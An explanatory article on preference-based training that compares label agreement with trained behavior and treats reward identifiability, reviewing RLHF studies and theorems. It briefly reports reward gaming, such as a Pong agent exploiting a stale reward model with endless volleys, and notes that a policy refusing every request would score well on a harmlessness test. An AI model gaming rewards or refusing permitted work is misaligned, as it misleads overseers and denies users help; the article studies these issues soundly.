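# When Disagreeing Preference Labels Train the Same Behavior: Reward Identifiability and What Label Agreement Measures

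## From preference labels to trained behavior

Preference-based training teaches an AI system from comparisons. A labeller compares two pieces of behavior, such as two answers to one question or two clips of a simulated robot, and records which is better or that they tie. This record is a preference label. Training uses a large set of labels to build a numerical estimate of how good any behavior is, then adjusts the system until its behavior scores well. When people supply the labels, researchers call the procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers use it to turn a language model that has only learned to continue text into an assistant that follows instructions.

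The method helps because people can often recognize good behavior that they could not specify in a formula. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) taught a simulated robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, which took people less than an hour. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied it to general requests and produced InstructGPT. Their labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times its size.

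Preference labels are noisy, so developers check them, usually by counting how often two labellers or two sources of labels agree. But sets of labels that mostly agree can still train systems that behave differently, and sets that often disagree can train systems that behave alike. The explanation lies in the steps that turn labels into behavior.

### Collecting labels

Training adjusts a policy, the rule a system uses to choose what to do. A robot's policy maps each situation to an action, while a language model's policy is a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The pairs that labellers compare usually come from the policy or an earlier version of it.

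Christiano and colleagues showed contractors two clips, each one to two seconds long. Contractors could pick a clip, call the two equally good, or decline to compare them, and the researchers excluded pairs that contractors declined to compare. Contractors took three to five seconds on average to answer. Ouyang and colleagues saved labelling time by asking labelers to rank four to nine responses at once. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so four responses yield six labels and nine yield 36.

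Programs and language models can also supply preference labels. In some experiments, Christiano and colleagues had a program compute each label from the task's true reward. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes systems in which another language model supplies the labels. It also describes a related method for mathematics and code that replaces preference labels with an automatic checker's score for each answer.

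Label agreement depends on how the pairs are chosen. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward estimators and asked people about the pairs on which the estimators' predictions varied most. A selection full of close calls will tend to produce less agreement than one full of obvious cases.

### Fitting a reward model

A reward function, written r, scores behavior with a number. For a language model, r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x. For a robot, the reward arrives step by step, and what matters is the total over a trajectory (a whole episode of states and actions) or over a fragment of one. This total is the return. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, define it for a fragment of n steps as

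$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t \, r(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

where $s_t$ is the state at step t, $a_t$ is the action, and γ is a discount rate between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Christiano and colleagues leave out the discount for their short clips and add up the rewards.

Nobody observes the reward function behind a labeller's choices. Training estimates it with a neural network, the reward model, and to do so it needs an assumption about how rewards produce labels. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model:

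$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left side is the probability that the labeller prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. It is 50% when the rewards are equal, 73% when $y_1$'s reward is higher by 1, and 95% when it is higher by 3. Elo ratings in chess similarly use the gap between two players' ratings to predict who wins. For clips, the two returns replace the two rewards.

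Fitting then means choosing the r under which the observed labels are most probable. With $y_i^+$ for the preferred response in pair i and $y_i^-$ for the other, the training procedure minimizes the loss

$$L(r) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^+) - r(x_i,y_i^-)\big)$$

A pair adds about 0.05 to the loss if the reward model scores the preferred option 3 points higher than the other, and about 3.05 if it scores it 3 points lower. Christiano and colleagues treat a tie as half a label in each direction, which pushes the two returns closer together.

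The loss depends only on differences in reward. Adding 10 to every response's score leaves the loss unchanged, so the labels don't determine which score counts as zero. Ouyang and colleagues therefore set the zero point themselves, shifting the scores so that example answers written by their labellers average zero. A reward that the data determine only in part is called partially identifiable, and the simplest case is a reward known only up to an added constant.

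The Bradley–Terry model can also misdescribe people's preferences. For example, no set of scores fits someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove that in such cases fitting estimates the Bradley–Terry model closest to the labellers' actual choice probabilities, with more weight on the pairs that come up more often. People also make occasional mistakes even when one clip is plainly better, so Christiano and colleagues' version of the model assumes that a labeller answers at random 10% of the time.

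### Optimizing the policy

The last step trains the policy, written π, to earn more reward according to the reward model. In robot and game tasks, the goal is to maximize expected return, and a policy that achieves the maximum is called optimal.

Language-model training adds a brake. In the form that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give it, the objective is

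$$\max_{\pi} \;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

with the second term also averaged over prompts. Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, the model as it stood before preference training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new response distribution has moved from the old one, and it is zero when the two are identical. The weight β sets the price of moving. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for charging it. The penalty deters the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the policy close to the sort of text on which the reward model learned to judge. Rafailov and colleagues also introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits the policy to the labels without a separate reward model.

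From here on, r is a reward, π is a policy, and β is the weight of the KL penalty. Liu and colleagues instead write τ for the penalty weight, and Skalse and colleagues use β for how reliably a labeller picks the better item.

### What "the same behavior" means

Suppose two sets of labels have each gone through this pipeline. Do they train the same behavior? The answer depends on what one compares.

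Theoretical work often treats two reward functions as matching if the same policies are optimal under both. Two such functions may still rank a pair of suboptimal policies in opposite order, but Skalse and colleagues point out that ambiguity about the reward is harmless when every candidate reward leads to the same result in the application at hand.

Comparing action probabilities is stricter than comparing sets of optimal policies. Two policies match in this sense if each action, or each response to a prompt, has the same probability under both. The distinction matters because many policies are not optimal. They occasionally choose worse actions, with probabilities that depend on how much worse those actions are. Skalse and colleagues prove separate theorems for the two cases. Any change to the reward that preserves the action probabilities of such a policy also preserves the set of optimal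 policies, but some changes that preserve the set of optimal policies alter the action probabilities.

Another measure is the policy's score on a test. Christiano and colleagues report how much true reward a policy earns. Stiennon and colleagues report how often people prefer a policy's summaries to human-written ones, which was 61% of the time for their smaller model trained on feedback and 43% for a model ten times larger trained only on examples. Ouyang and colleagues rely mainly on a win rate, the share of comparisons in which judges prefer one policy's answers to another's. *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) divides a simulated walker's return by the return of a policy trained on the true reward.

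Most experiments measure only the test score, since a language model has far too many possible responses for anyone to compare all their probabilities. But a finding that two policies "perform the same" on average doesn't show that they behave the same way. One assistant could win 60% of its comparisons by being accurate, and another could win the same share by being pleasant.

### What "agreement" means

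The word "agreement" is also ambiguous. It can mean agreement among labellers within one group, between two separate sources of labels, or between a reward model and the labels it is meant to predict.

Agreement between labellers measures how often individuals in one pool give the same answers. Ouyang and colleagues found that their training labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Agreement between label sources compares the labels from two sources, such as contractors and researchers, or a crowd's majority vote and a program. Below, "label agreement" means agreement between sources. Stiennon and colleagues report both kinds. Researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, and the hired labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time.

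A crowd's majority label can match a program's label on every pair even when people in the crowd often disagree with each other. Suppose 50 people label every pair and split 26 to 24 each time, with the majority always siding with the program. The majority then agrees with the program 100% of the time, but two people drawn at random from the crowd agree only 49% of the time. Metcalf and colleagues sensibly measure the two kinds of agreement separately.

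Reward-model accuracy is the share of labelled pairs in which the reward model gives the preferred item the higher score. In a test by Ouyang and colleagues, reward models reached 72.4% accuracy in predicting the choices of labellers who had supplied their training data and 69.6% for labellers who had not. The first figure is close to the 72.6% rate at which the training labellers agreed with one another, so the reward models predicted a labeller's choice roughly as well as another labeller's choice would have. These accuracies cover only the pairs in the data. Accuracy also ignores how far apart the two scores are, whereas the training loss depends on that difference.

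Liu and colleagues warn that accuracy on held-out pairs does not guarantee good behavior, because optimization steers a model toward responses that may be rare or absent in the labelled data. An early example is an experiment in which Christiano and colleagues gathered all their labels at the start of training and computed them from the true reward, which ruled out human error. Their Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without scoring any, which led to endlessly repeating volleys.

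### Four responses and two labellers

A small example shows how these measures can part ways. Mira and Tom each rank four responses to the same prompt. Mira's order is A, B, C, D. Tom also puts A first but reverses the rest, so his order is A, D, C, B. Their rankings yield six labels each:

| Pair | Mira prefers | Tom prefers | Same label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | A | yes |
| A and C | A | A | yes |
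| A and D | A | A | yes |
| B and C | B | C | no |
| B and D | B | D | no |
| C and D | C | D | no |

They agree on three pairs of six. On a dashboard, 50% agreement would look like a disaster, since coin flips would do as well. Yet an optimizer that picks the top-scoring response picks A under both sets of labels. All the disagreement concerns responses that this optimizer never chooses. (It does need A to be on offer. Take A away and Mira's labels select B while Tom's select D.)

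With a different optimizer, one that maximizes a KL-penalized objective, the two sets of labels can train different policies. Suppose the reward model trained on Mira's labels scores A, B, C and D at 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the one trained on Tom's scores them at 3, 0, 1 and 2. Let the reference policy give each response a probability of one quarter, and let β be 1. The optimal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where r is the response's score, and rescales the results to sum to 1. With Mira's labels, this policy answers A 64% of the time, B 24%, C 9% and D 3%. With Tom's labels, the probabilities of B and D are swapped, though A is still the best response.

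A test that counts only how often the system answers A would not distinguish the two policies, because both answer A 64% of the time. If Mira instead grades the answers on her own scale of 3 to 0, the policy trained on her labels averages 2.49 and the one trained on Tom's averages 2.08.

Labels that mostly agree can also train different behavior. Lena ranks the responses B, A, C, D. She agrees with Mira on five of the six pairs, far more than Tom does, but with her labels the optimizer that picks the top response picks B instead of A. The same can happen with reward models. Measured against Mira's labels, a model that misorders only C and D and a model that misorders only A and B are both 83% accurate, but the optimizer picks A with the first and B with the second.

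There are two mismatches between label agreement and trained behavior to explain. Label sources can disagree on many pairs and still train policies that perform alike, as Metcalf and colleagues found with simulated walkers. Label sources that agree on nearly every pair can also train policies that behave differently, and so can reward models that match the labels equally well.

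## Experiments in which labels disagreed and policies performed alike

Researchers who develop preference-based training methods usually have a program compute the labels from a task's own reward function instead of paying people for them. They assume that a method that works with the program's labels will also work with people's. Metcalf and colleagues at Apple tested that assumption by training policies on both kinds of label.

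### A simulated walker with two sources of labels

The tasks come from the DeepMind Control suite, a set of physics simulations. A two-legged figure has to stand, walk or run, and each task has a hand-written reward function. For each task, the researchers used the same learning algorithm to train three policies: one on the hand-written reward, one on a reward model fitted to synthetic labels, and one on a reward model fitted to human labels.

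The synthetic labeller adds up the task's reward over each clip and prefers the clip with the higher total, reporting a tie only when the totals are equal. For the human labels, 50 people judged each pair after reading a description of the task. They had the same options, including a tie, as the contractors of Christiano and colleagues. The majority answer became the label, and the researchers dropped a pair if most people couldn't tell which clip was better. The study included 2,033 people from 46 countries.

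Feedback came in ten rounds, one every 20,000 training steps from step 10,000 to step 190,000. Each round supplied 100 labelled pairs, so each policy used 1,000 labels in total. Training then continued to step 500,000 without new labels.

Only the first round is a controlled comparison. The policies explored without any information about the task until step 10,000, so both label sources judged the same clips for all three tasks. The crowd couldn't judge 27 of the 200 pairs, which left 173. The researchers fitted reward models to samples of 100 pairs and trained each policy for 20,000 steps. The table gives normalized returns, where 1 equals the return of the policy trained on the hand-written reward.

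| Task | Same label | Normalized return, human labels | Normalized return, synthetic labels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 71% | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.12 |
| Walk | 75% | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.18 |
| Run | 58% | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.05 |

The label sources disagreed most on running, where the policies performed most alike, and agreed most on walking, where the policies' performance differed most. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that policies can perform similarly without strong label agreement.

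In the table, human labels outperformed synthetic labels on all three tasks, even though the test uses the reward function that produced the synthetic labels. A label's usefulness must therefore depend on more than its agreement with the true reward.

### Problems with the first-round comparison

With only three tasks, label match and performance gap would rank the tasks in the same order one time in six even if the two measures were unrelated.

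In the first round, the crowd sometimes reported ties, but the synthetic labeller never did. If these ties count as mismatches in the match rates, as the definition of a match suggests, then some of the disagreement is between "slightly better" and "about the same". This disagreement is mild, because a tie draws the two scores together without reversing them.

If a fifth of the crowd's labels on running were ties, 58% would match the other source and 22% would name the opposite clip. The sources would then match on 72.5% of the pairs for which the crowd had a preference. But ties can't explain all the disagreement. On walking, only 25% of the labels failed to match, so at most 25% were ties, and Metcalf and colleagues found a similar share of ties on every task. On running, 42% failed to match, so roughly 17% or more of the crowd's labels must have named the opposite clip.

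Metcalf and colleagues suspect that ties also explain why the human labels did better. Early clips mostly show a figure flailing. The synthetic labeller picks a winner however small the difference, while people can say that neither clip is good. This explanation is plausible and easy to test. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024), which Metcalf also co-wrote, describes a synthetic labeller that reports a tie whenever the two totals differ by less than 0.5% of the recent average return. Running that labeller on the same pairs would show how much of the gap comes from ties.

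The argument depends mostly on the result for running, which may be weak evidence. A normalized return near 1 shows only that a policy performed about as well as the one trained on the true reward. Running is the hardest of the three tasks, and after 20,000 steps even the true-reward policy had probably not learned much. Later results fit this explanation. Averaged over the first 190,000 steps, the ratio for running was about 0.4 with either source of labels, so the early parity with the true-reward policy did not last. The researchers also trained policies on the 100 pairs that most divided the crowd. Those policies reached 0.87 on running, against 0.44 on standing and 0.49 on walking. If even the most contested labels can train a policy that nearly matches the true-reward policy on running, then that policy is a low standard, and equal scores on running are poor evidence that disagreements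 cancel out.

Similar returns can also hide different behavior. The policy that learned to walk from human labels actually ran, since one frame shows it with both feet off the ground. (For the policy that learned to run, the frames don't settle whether both feet ever left the ground together. If they didn't, the two policies had swapped gaits.)

### The full runs

Over all ten rounds, average normalized returns looked like this:

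| Training steps | Labels | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 190,000 | Human | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Up to 190,000 | Synthetic | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| 190,000 to 500,000 | Human | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| 190,000 to 500,000 | Synthetic | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

The averages differ by at most 0.02 until the last round of feedback, and by more afterward. The gap is largest on standing, where the policy trained on human labels barely improved for the rest of the run.

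The first half of this result is better evidence of similar performance than the first round is, because by then the policies had learned something, but it is weaker evidence about label agreement. After the first round, each policy generated its own clips, so the two sources labelled different pairs, and a policy's score reflects its clips as well as its labels. The second half is evidence against similar performance despite disagreement, since over the full runs the two sources matched least on standing, where the policies also ended up furthest apart.

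Metcalf and colleagues argue that the policies separated because people can no longer guide a policy well once its clips all come close to the target. The crowd's own consistency makes this less clear. Fleiss' κ, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was near 0.1 in the first round and 0.45 in the last. People agreed with each other most in that last round, after which their policies fell behind.

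At least two other explanations are plausible. First, the test uses the reward function that produced the synthetic labels, so a crowd that consistently applied a different idea of what counts as standing well would still score badly. Second, step 190,000 is also when the labels stop. Each policy then trains for another 310,000 steps on a reward model that is no longer corrected, so any difference between that model and the task reward can grow. The Pong agent that learned endless volleys had also trained on a reward model that received no new labels.

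The researchers also tested whether agreement within the crowd could identify the better labels. After the first round, they trained policies on the 100 pairs with the most agreement, 100 random pairs, and the 100 pairs with the least agreement. The normalized returns, in that order, were 0.55, 0.66 and 0.44 on standing, and 0.56, 0.87 and 0.49 on walking. The high-agreement pairs produced a higher return than the random pairs only on running, at 1.08 against 1.01, and that difference was within one standard deviation.

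Discarding contested pairs didn't help, and on walking it hurt a lot. But the test was weak. There were 173 usable pairs, so the 100 with the most agreement and the 100 with the least had 27 in common. Only about 30 pairs showed even moderate agreement, so the crowd was fairly divided on most of the "high-agreement" pairs.

### Other comparisons of people with programs

Christiano and colleagues compared human labels with synthetic ones in 2017, and their results varied by task. On simulated robots, human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient. On most Atari games, human labels did as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as a set of synthetic labels 40% smaller.

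The exceptions are more informative. On the game Qbert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game confuse people. On the driving game Enduro, the agent trained on human labels did better than the one trained on the game's true score. An agent exploring at random rarely overtakes another car, so it learns little from the score, but the contractors tended to reward any progress toward overtaking. The synthetic labeller calls two clips a tie if neither earns any points, whereas a person can still prefer the one in which the car gets closer. Similarly, Christiano and colleagues had told contractors to prefer clips in which a four-legged robot called Ant stood upright, and this taught it better than the task's own bonus for staying upright.

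In Enduro and Ant, the labels differed from the true reward in ways that helped the policy earn more of it. A label-agreement score would count these differences as errors. The evidence is thin because each human-label result comes from a single run, while the synthetic-label results are averages of three or five runs.

A later Atari study, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), found that agents trained on human labels performed worse than those trained on synthetic labels, and attributed part of the gap to labelling mistakes. People mislabelled between 5% and 10% of pairs. Errors at that rate made little difference in most games but greatly reduced performance in Montezuma's Revenge.

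Whether two label sources are interchangeable may depend on the learning algorithm too. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) compares three training methods on human labels and on labels from a program that follows the task reward. Two of the methods gave similar results with either source. The third did much worse with the program's labels. It used the same reward-modelling method as one of the other two but a different algorithm to train the policy.

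Newer results are also mixed. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Uni-RLHF*, collected crowd labels for 30 tasks and found that policies trained on them were competitive with policies trained on hand-designed rewards. They also report that Kim and colleagues had earlier found that human and synthetic labels often disagreed. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses Kim and colleagues' human labels for three locomotion datasets and new ones for four robot-arm tasks. Averaged over all seven, policies scored 78.6 with labels from a program and 75.5 with human labels.

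The two averages are close, and most of the gap between them comes from one walker dataset, where the score fell from 108.1 with the program's labels to 90.8 with human ones. On the other six datasets, the average was 73.7 with the program's labels and 72.9 with human ones. On a hopping robot, human labels gave a slightly higher score. Someone who tested only the hopper and the robot arms would conclude that the source of the labels hardly matters.

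### AI labels and human labels for language models

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known comparison for language models in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They had a large language model, PaLM 2 L, label response pairs from existing datasets that humans had already labeled. They trained one reward model on each set of labels and used each reward model to train a small version of PaLM 2. Human evaluators compared the resulting policies with each other and with a baseline that had no preference training.

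| Task | AI labels matching human labels | Policy from human labels | Policy from AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | 78% | preferred to baseline 73% of the time | preferred to baseline 71% of the time |
| Helpful dialogue | 69% | preferred to baseline 64% of the time | preferred to baseline 63% of the time |
| Harmless dialogue | 72% | 76% of responses harmless | 88% of responses harmless |

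When evaluators compared the two summarization policies, they split 50–50. For helpful dialogue, the policy trained on AI labels won 52% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from a tie. So two sets of labels that differ on roughly a fifth to a third of pairs trained policies that people liked equally well.

In harmless dialogue, the policy trained on AI labels produced harmful responses 12% of the time, compared with 24% for the policy trained on human labels and 36% for the baseline. Yet the match rate for this task lies between the other two, so a developer could not have used the three match rates to predict which task would diverge. The measure also differed from the one used in the other tasks, because evaluators rated each response as harmless or harmful instead of choosing between policies. A policy that declined every request would presumably do very well on such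 a test, so the figures don't show that the AI labels trained a better assistant overall.

Lee and colleagues measured the 78% figure only on pairs for which the human labeller had expressed high confidence, and the rate on the full set would probably be lower. They compare the 78% with the 73–77% agreement among people that Stiennon and colleagues reported. That comparison slightly favours the AI labels, because the human figure also covers less clear-cut pairs.

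The policies may also behave differently despite their equal win rates. Lee and colleagues noticed in the summaries that the policy trained on human labels sometimes invented plausible details, such as an age missing from the original post, and that the policy trained on AI labels sometimes wrote run-on sentences. A check on 70 examples found no statistically significant difference in accuracy, coverage or coherence, but a sample that small would reveal only a large difference. How they chose the final policies may also have narrowed the gap. From each training run, they took four high-scoring versions and kept the best, as judged by a language model and by their own reading of a dozen examples.

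Lee and colleagues tested their expectation that labels closer to human labels would produce better policies. Two prompts for the labelling model gave summarization labels that matched human labels 76.1% and 78.0% of the time. Evaluators preferred the policy trained on the better-matched labels 59% of the time, or 55% after a correction for its longer summaries. A difference of about two percentage points in label agreement went with a visible difference in the policies. Oddly, the reward model behind the losing policy predicted held-out human labels more accurately (77.9%) than the one behind the winning policy (74.2%).

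Another of their experiments casts doubt on whether the two-point difference in agreement explains that result. When they replaced the large labelling model with a much smaller one, the same size as the policy, label match fell from 78.0% to 62.7%. But evaluators still preferred the resulting policy to the baseline 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the policy trained on the larger model's labels, and the difference was not statistically significant. If a two-point difference in agreement produced a 59% win rate, a fifteen-point difference should have had a much larger effect than this. It seems more likely that the two prompts differed in something besides how often their labels matched.

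The form of the labels may explain why the small labeller did so well. Lee and colleagues recorded each AI label as a probability, such as 60% for one response and 40% for the other, and trained the reward model to reproduce that probability. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a label of 55% corresponds to a reward difference of only 0.2, while a label of 95% corresponds to 2.9. The match rate gives both labels equal weight.

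The small labeller was also badly biased by the order of the responses. In 56% of pairs it favored the same position, usually the second, even after the researchers swapped the responses. They averaged the two answers, which would have turned many of these judgments into near-ties. Whether a near-tie counts as a match is almost a coin flip, but near-ties barely affect the reward model. Metcalf and colleagues' crowd may have benefited similarly when it reported ties on early clips.

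### When neither set of labels teaches much

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) compares policies trained purely on labels from GPT-4o with policies trained purely on human labels, both using direct preference optimization. These policies were reference points for a method meant to save human effort by sending people only the pairs that an AI labeller probably got wrong. The figures below show how often another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, preferred each policy's responses to those of a baseline without preference training.

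| Labels | Dialogue | Summarization |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| Human, after corrections | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| Human, original | 51.0% | 59.4% |

The corrected labels, which Xu and colleagues use as their human standard, beat GPT-4o clearly on dialogue and barely on summaries. But these labels are only partly human, because Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on the original human labels and then reversed every label it contradicted (25% for dialogue and 20% for summaries). Against the original human labels, GPT-4o trails by 1.8 points on dialogue and 0.2 on summaries. With 4,000 test prompts, chance alone moves each percentage score by about 0.8 points, so the gap on summaries is negligible and the gap on dialogue is uncertain.

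On summaries, different labels seem to have produced similar policies. On dialogue, the GPT-4o policy and the original-human policy both have win rates close to 50%, so it is unsurprising that they perform alike, since neither improved much on the baseline. As with the walker that had barely begun to run, comparing label sources is informative only if training on at least one of them improved the policy. More improvement was possible on dialogue, because the corrected labels, which differ from the original human labels on a quarter of the pairs, raised the win rate by 4.7 points. On summaries, reversing a fifth of the labels raised it by 0.8 points.

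Differences of a point or two may also depend on who judges. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) compared expert and crowd judgments of responses from six language models but trained no policies. On pairs where the experts agreed among themselves and the crowd workers did too, the two groups still gave different labels 23.6% of the time and named opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Both groups nonetheless ranked the six models in the same order, because most of the disagreements cancelled out in the averages.

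Jha is rightly cautious about that result. Changing the group of judges typically moved a model's win rate by about 1.9 points, more than several of the gaps between policies reported above. Jha estimates that the change would reorder at least one pair of models 28% of the time in a ranking of six and 86% of the time in a ranking of ten. Language-model judges like the one Xu and colleagues used raise the same problem. The three Jha tested agreed with the crowd more often than with the experts, by roughly 4 to 7 points.

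### Which pairs the sources disagree on

*Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (Tao and Li, 2024) reports the lowest match rate in any of these language-model experiments, 60.6%. Tao and Li trained a 125-million-parameter language model on some of the human labels in a dialogue dataset, had it label the remaining pairs, and compared its labels with the human ones. They then trained two versions of each of five larger models, one on the small model's labels and one on the human labels for the same pairs. For each of the five, GPT-4 preferred the version trained on the small model's labels about half the time. Each comparison used only 100 prompts, so a true win rate of 45% or 55% would be hard to rule out.

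Tao and Li then split the tiny model's labels into those that matched human labels and those that contradicted them. They scored the resulting policies with a separate large reward model that stands in for human judgment. A policy trained only on the matching labels scored 4.78, and one trained on all the labels, including thousands that contradicted the human ones, scored almost the same, at 4.84.

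Even a policy trained only on contradicting labels scored 4.01, against about 2.2 for the model before any training. But before preference training, Tao and Li also trained each policy to imitate the responses that its labels preferred. In the contradicting pairs, those responses scored 5.17 on average, far better than the untrained model's typical responses, so imitating them would help even if every preference were backwards. The improvement therefore doesn't show that reversed preferences teach good behavior.

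The tiny model and the human labellers mostly disagreed on pairs whose responses were similar in quality, so it made little difference which response a label favored. In pairs with matching labels, the preferred response scored 2.27 points higher than the other on average. In pairs with contradicting labels, the response that the tiny model preferred scored only 0.36 points lower on average, and it scored higher in 44.3% of those pairs. GPT-4's answers were also less consistent on the contradicting pairs. When asked about each pair ten times, it gave its more common answer 66% of the time on average, compared with 84% for pairs with matching labels.

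Label sources don't always disagree most on close calls. Jha found that experts and crowd workers disagreed about as often when the two models behind the responses were far apart in quality as when they were close. The gap between models is a cruder measure than Tao and Li's, since a better model can still give the worse answer to a particular prompt. Still, the finding is a reason to check how much the responses in contested pairs differ in quality before assuming that the pairs are all close calls.

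## What comparisons reveal about a reward and what they leave open

A preference label records which of two items is better, but not by how much. This preference strength matters whenever a policy faces a trade-off. A robot that can take a risky shortcut has to weigh the time it might save against the damage from a fall, and a language model that gets better at one kind of prompt may get worse at another. Comparisons can contain information about preference strength, but only under certain assumptions about the mistakes labellers make.

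### Data as a function of the reward

Skalse and colleagues treat a source of training data as a function f of the true reward. For comparisons, f(r) is a table of how often a labeller with reward r would prefer each item to every other item. Unlimited comparisons reveal the whole table and nothing more, so if two reward functions produce the same table, no learning algorithm can determine from comparisons which one the labeller has.

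That may be harmless. Let g(r) be whatever a developer wants to compute from the reward, such as the set of optimal policies. The data are good enough for this purpose if

$$f(r_1) = f(r_2) \;\Rightarrow\; g(r_1) = g(r_2) \quad \text{for all } r_1, r_2$$

When this condition fails, two labellers can agree on every pair and still want different policies.

Skalse and colleagues work out what several kinds of comparison leave open. They assume unlimited data and labellers who behave exactly as the model describes. A labeller who makes mistakes follows the Bradley–Terry model, applied to the returns G of two fragments or two whole trajectories. An error-free labeller always prefers the one with the higher return. A labeller can also compare lotteries, which are probability distributions $D_1$ and $D_2$ over whole trajectories, and prefer the one with the higher expected return:

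$$D_1 \succ D_2 \iff \mathbb{E}_{D_1}[G] > \mathbb{E}_{D_2}[G]$$

| Theorem | Items compared | Labels | What the data leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 | Fragments | With errors | Only the rewards of impossible transitions |
| 3.9 | Whole trajectories | With errors | Shaping, and the rewards of unreachable transitions |
| 3.10 | Fragments | Error-free | At least rescaling and the rewards of impossible transitions; apart from those rewards, at most any change that keeps the order of rewards and keeps zero at zero |
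| 3.11 | Whole trajectories | Error-free | At least shaping, rescaling and the rewards of unreachable transitions |
| 3.12 | Lotteries | Error-free | Exactly shaping, rescaling and the rewards of unreachable transitions |

A transition is a single step from one state to the next. Some transitions cannot happen and others lie where no episode can reach them, so their rewards never affect a comparison. Rescaling replaces r with cr for some positive number c. Shaping gives each state s a credit Φ(s) and replaces the reward with

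$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over a whole trajectory, all the credits cancel except the starting state's. In these theorems, every starting state has the same credit, so every return changes by the same amount and no comparison changes.

Theorem 3.8 shows that comparisons alone can reveal the reward of every possible step, but it relies on comparisons that nobody would ask a person to make. Fragments can have any length, including zero, so a labeller can compare a single step with nothing, and how often the labeller prefers the step reveals its reward. Real labellers usually compare clips of equal length, in which case adding the same constant to the reward of every step changes no label.

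### Why mistakes reveal preference strength

Error-free labels leave more open than labels with errors. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if a labeller prefers A to B with probability p, the difference in reward is

$$r(A) - r(B) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

An error-free labeller who values A more than B always picks A, however large or small the difference, so the labels reveal which option the labeller values more but not by how much.

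Some disagreement among labellers is therefore useful. If people share a reward but sometimes misjudge it, the pairs on which their answers split show how large the differences are. A pool that agreed on everything would teach only the order. (Disagreement between people who want different things is another matter.)

The order of a labeller's preferences can sometimes reveal their strength too. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, a labeller who prefers one step of kind A to two steps of kind B must value A more than twice as much as B. How much a developer can learn this way depends on which sequences of steps the environment allows, so Theorem 3.10 gives a range instead of an exact answer.

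Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give a simple example of why the ranking of outcomes doesn't determine the best policy. An agent can choose a safe action worth 0 or a gamble that is equally likely to win or lose, where losing is worth −10. If winning is worth 11, the gamble is worth 0.5 on average and the agent should take it, but if winning is worth only 9, the average is −0.5 and the agent should refuse. Two error-free labellers, one with each reward, would both rank winning above safety and safety above losing, so they would agree on every pair of outcomes despite wanting opposite policies.

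With Bradley–Terry errors, the labels would differ slightly. A labeller would mistakenly prefer safety to winning about once in 60,000 comparisons if winning is worth 11, and once in 8,100 if it is worth 9. No realistic dataset would reveal this difference. If all the rewards were ten times smaller, the labeller would choose winning 75% of the time in the first case and 71% in the second, which a few thousand labels could distinguish. Close comparisons provide most of the information about how strong a preference is, so a developer who discards pairs that labellers disagree on loses much of it.

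Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, prove a general version of this. They turn comparisons into approximate rewards by having a labeller compare each unfamiliar trajectory many times with one fixed trajectory. Standard reinforcement learning algorithms that tolerate small reward errors can then use these rewards. The number of comparisons needed for their guarantee grows with $1/\alpha^2$, where α is the smallest slope of the curve that turns reward differences into choice probabilities. The logistic curve is almost flat at large differences, so α can be tiny.

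### Judging a clip by its rewards or by its decisions

These results assume that people judge a clip by adding up the rewards in it. Knox and colleagues show that this assumption can make the right policy impossible to recover, even from unlimited labels. They use a weaker standard than Skalse and colleagues, counting a reward as recovered if it has the same optimal policies as the true one. Even by this standard, they prove that recovery can fail in three ways when only clips of equal length are compared.

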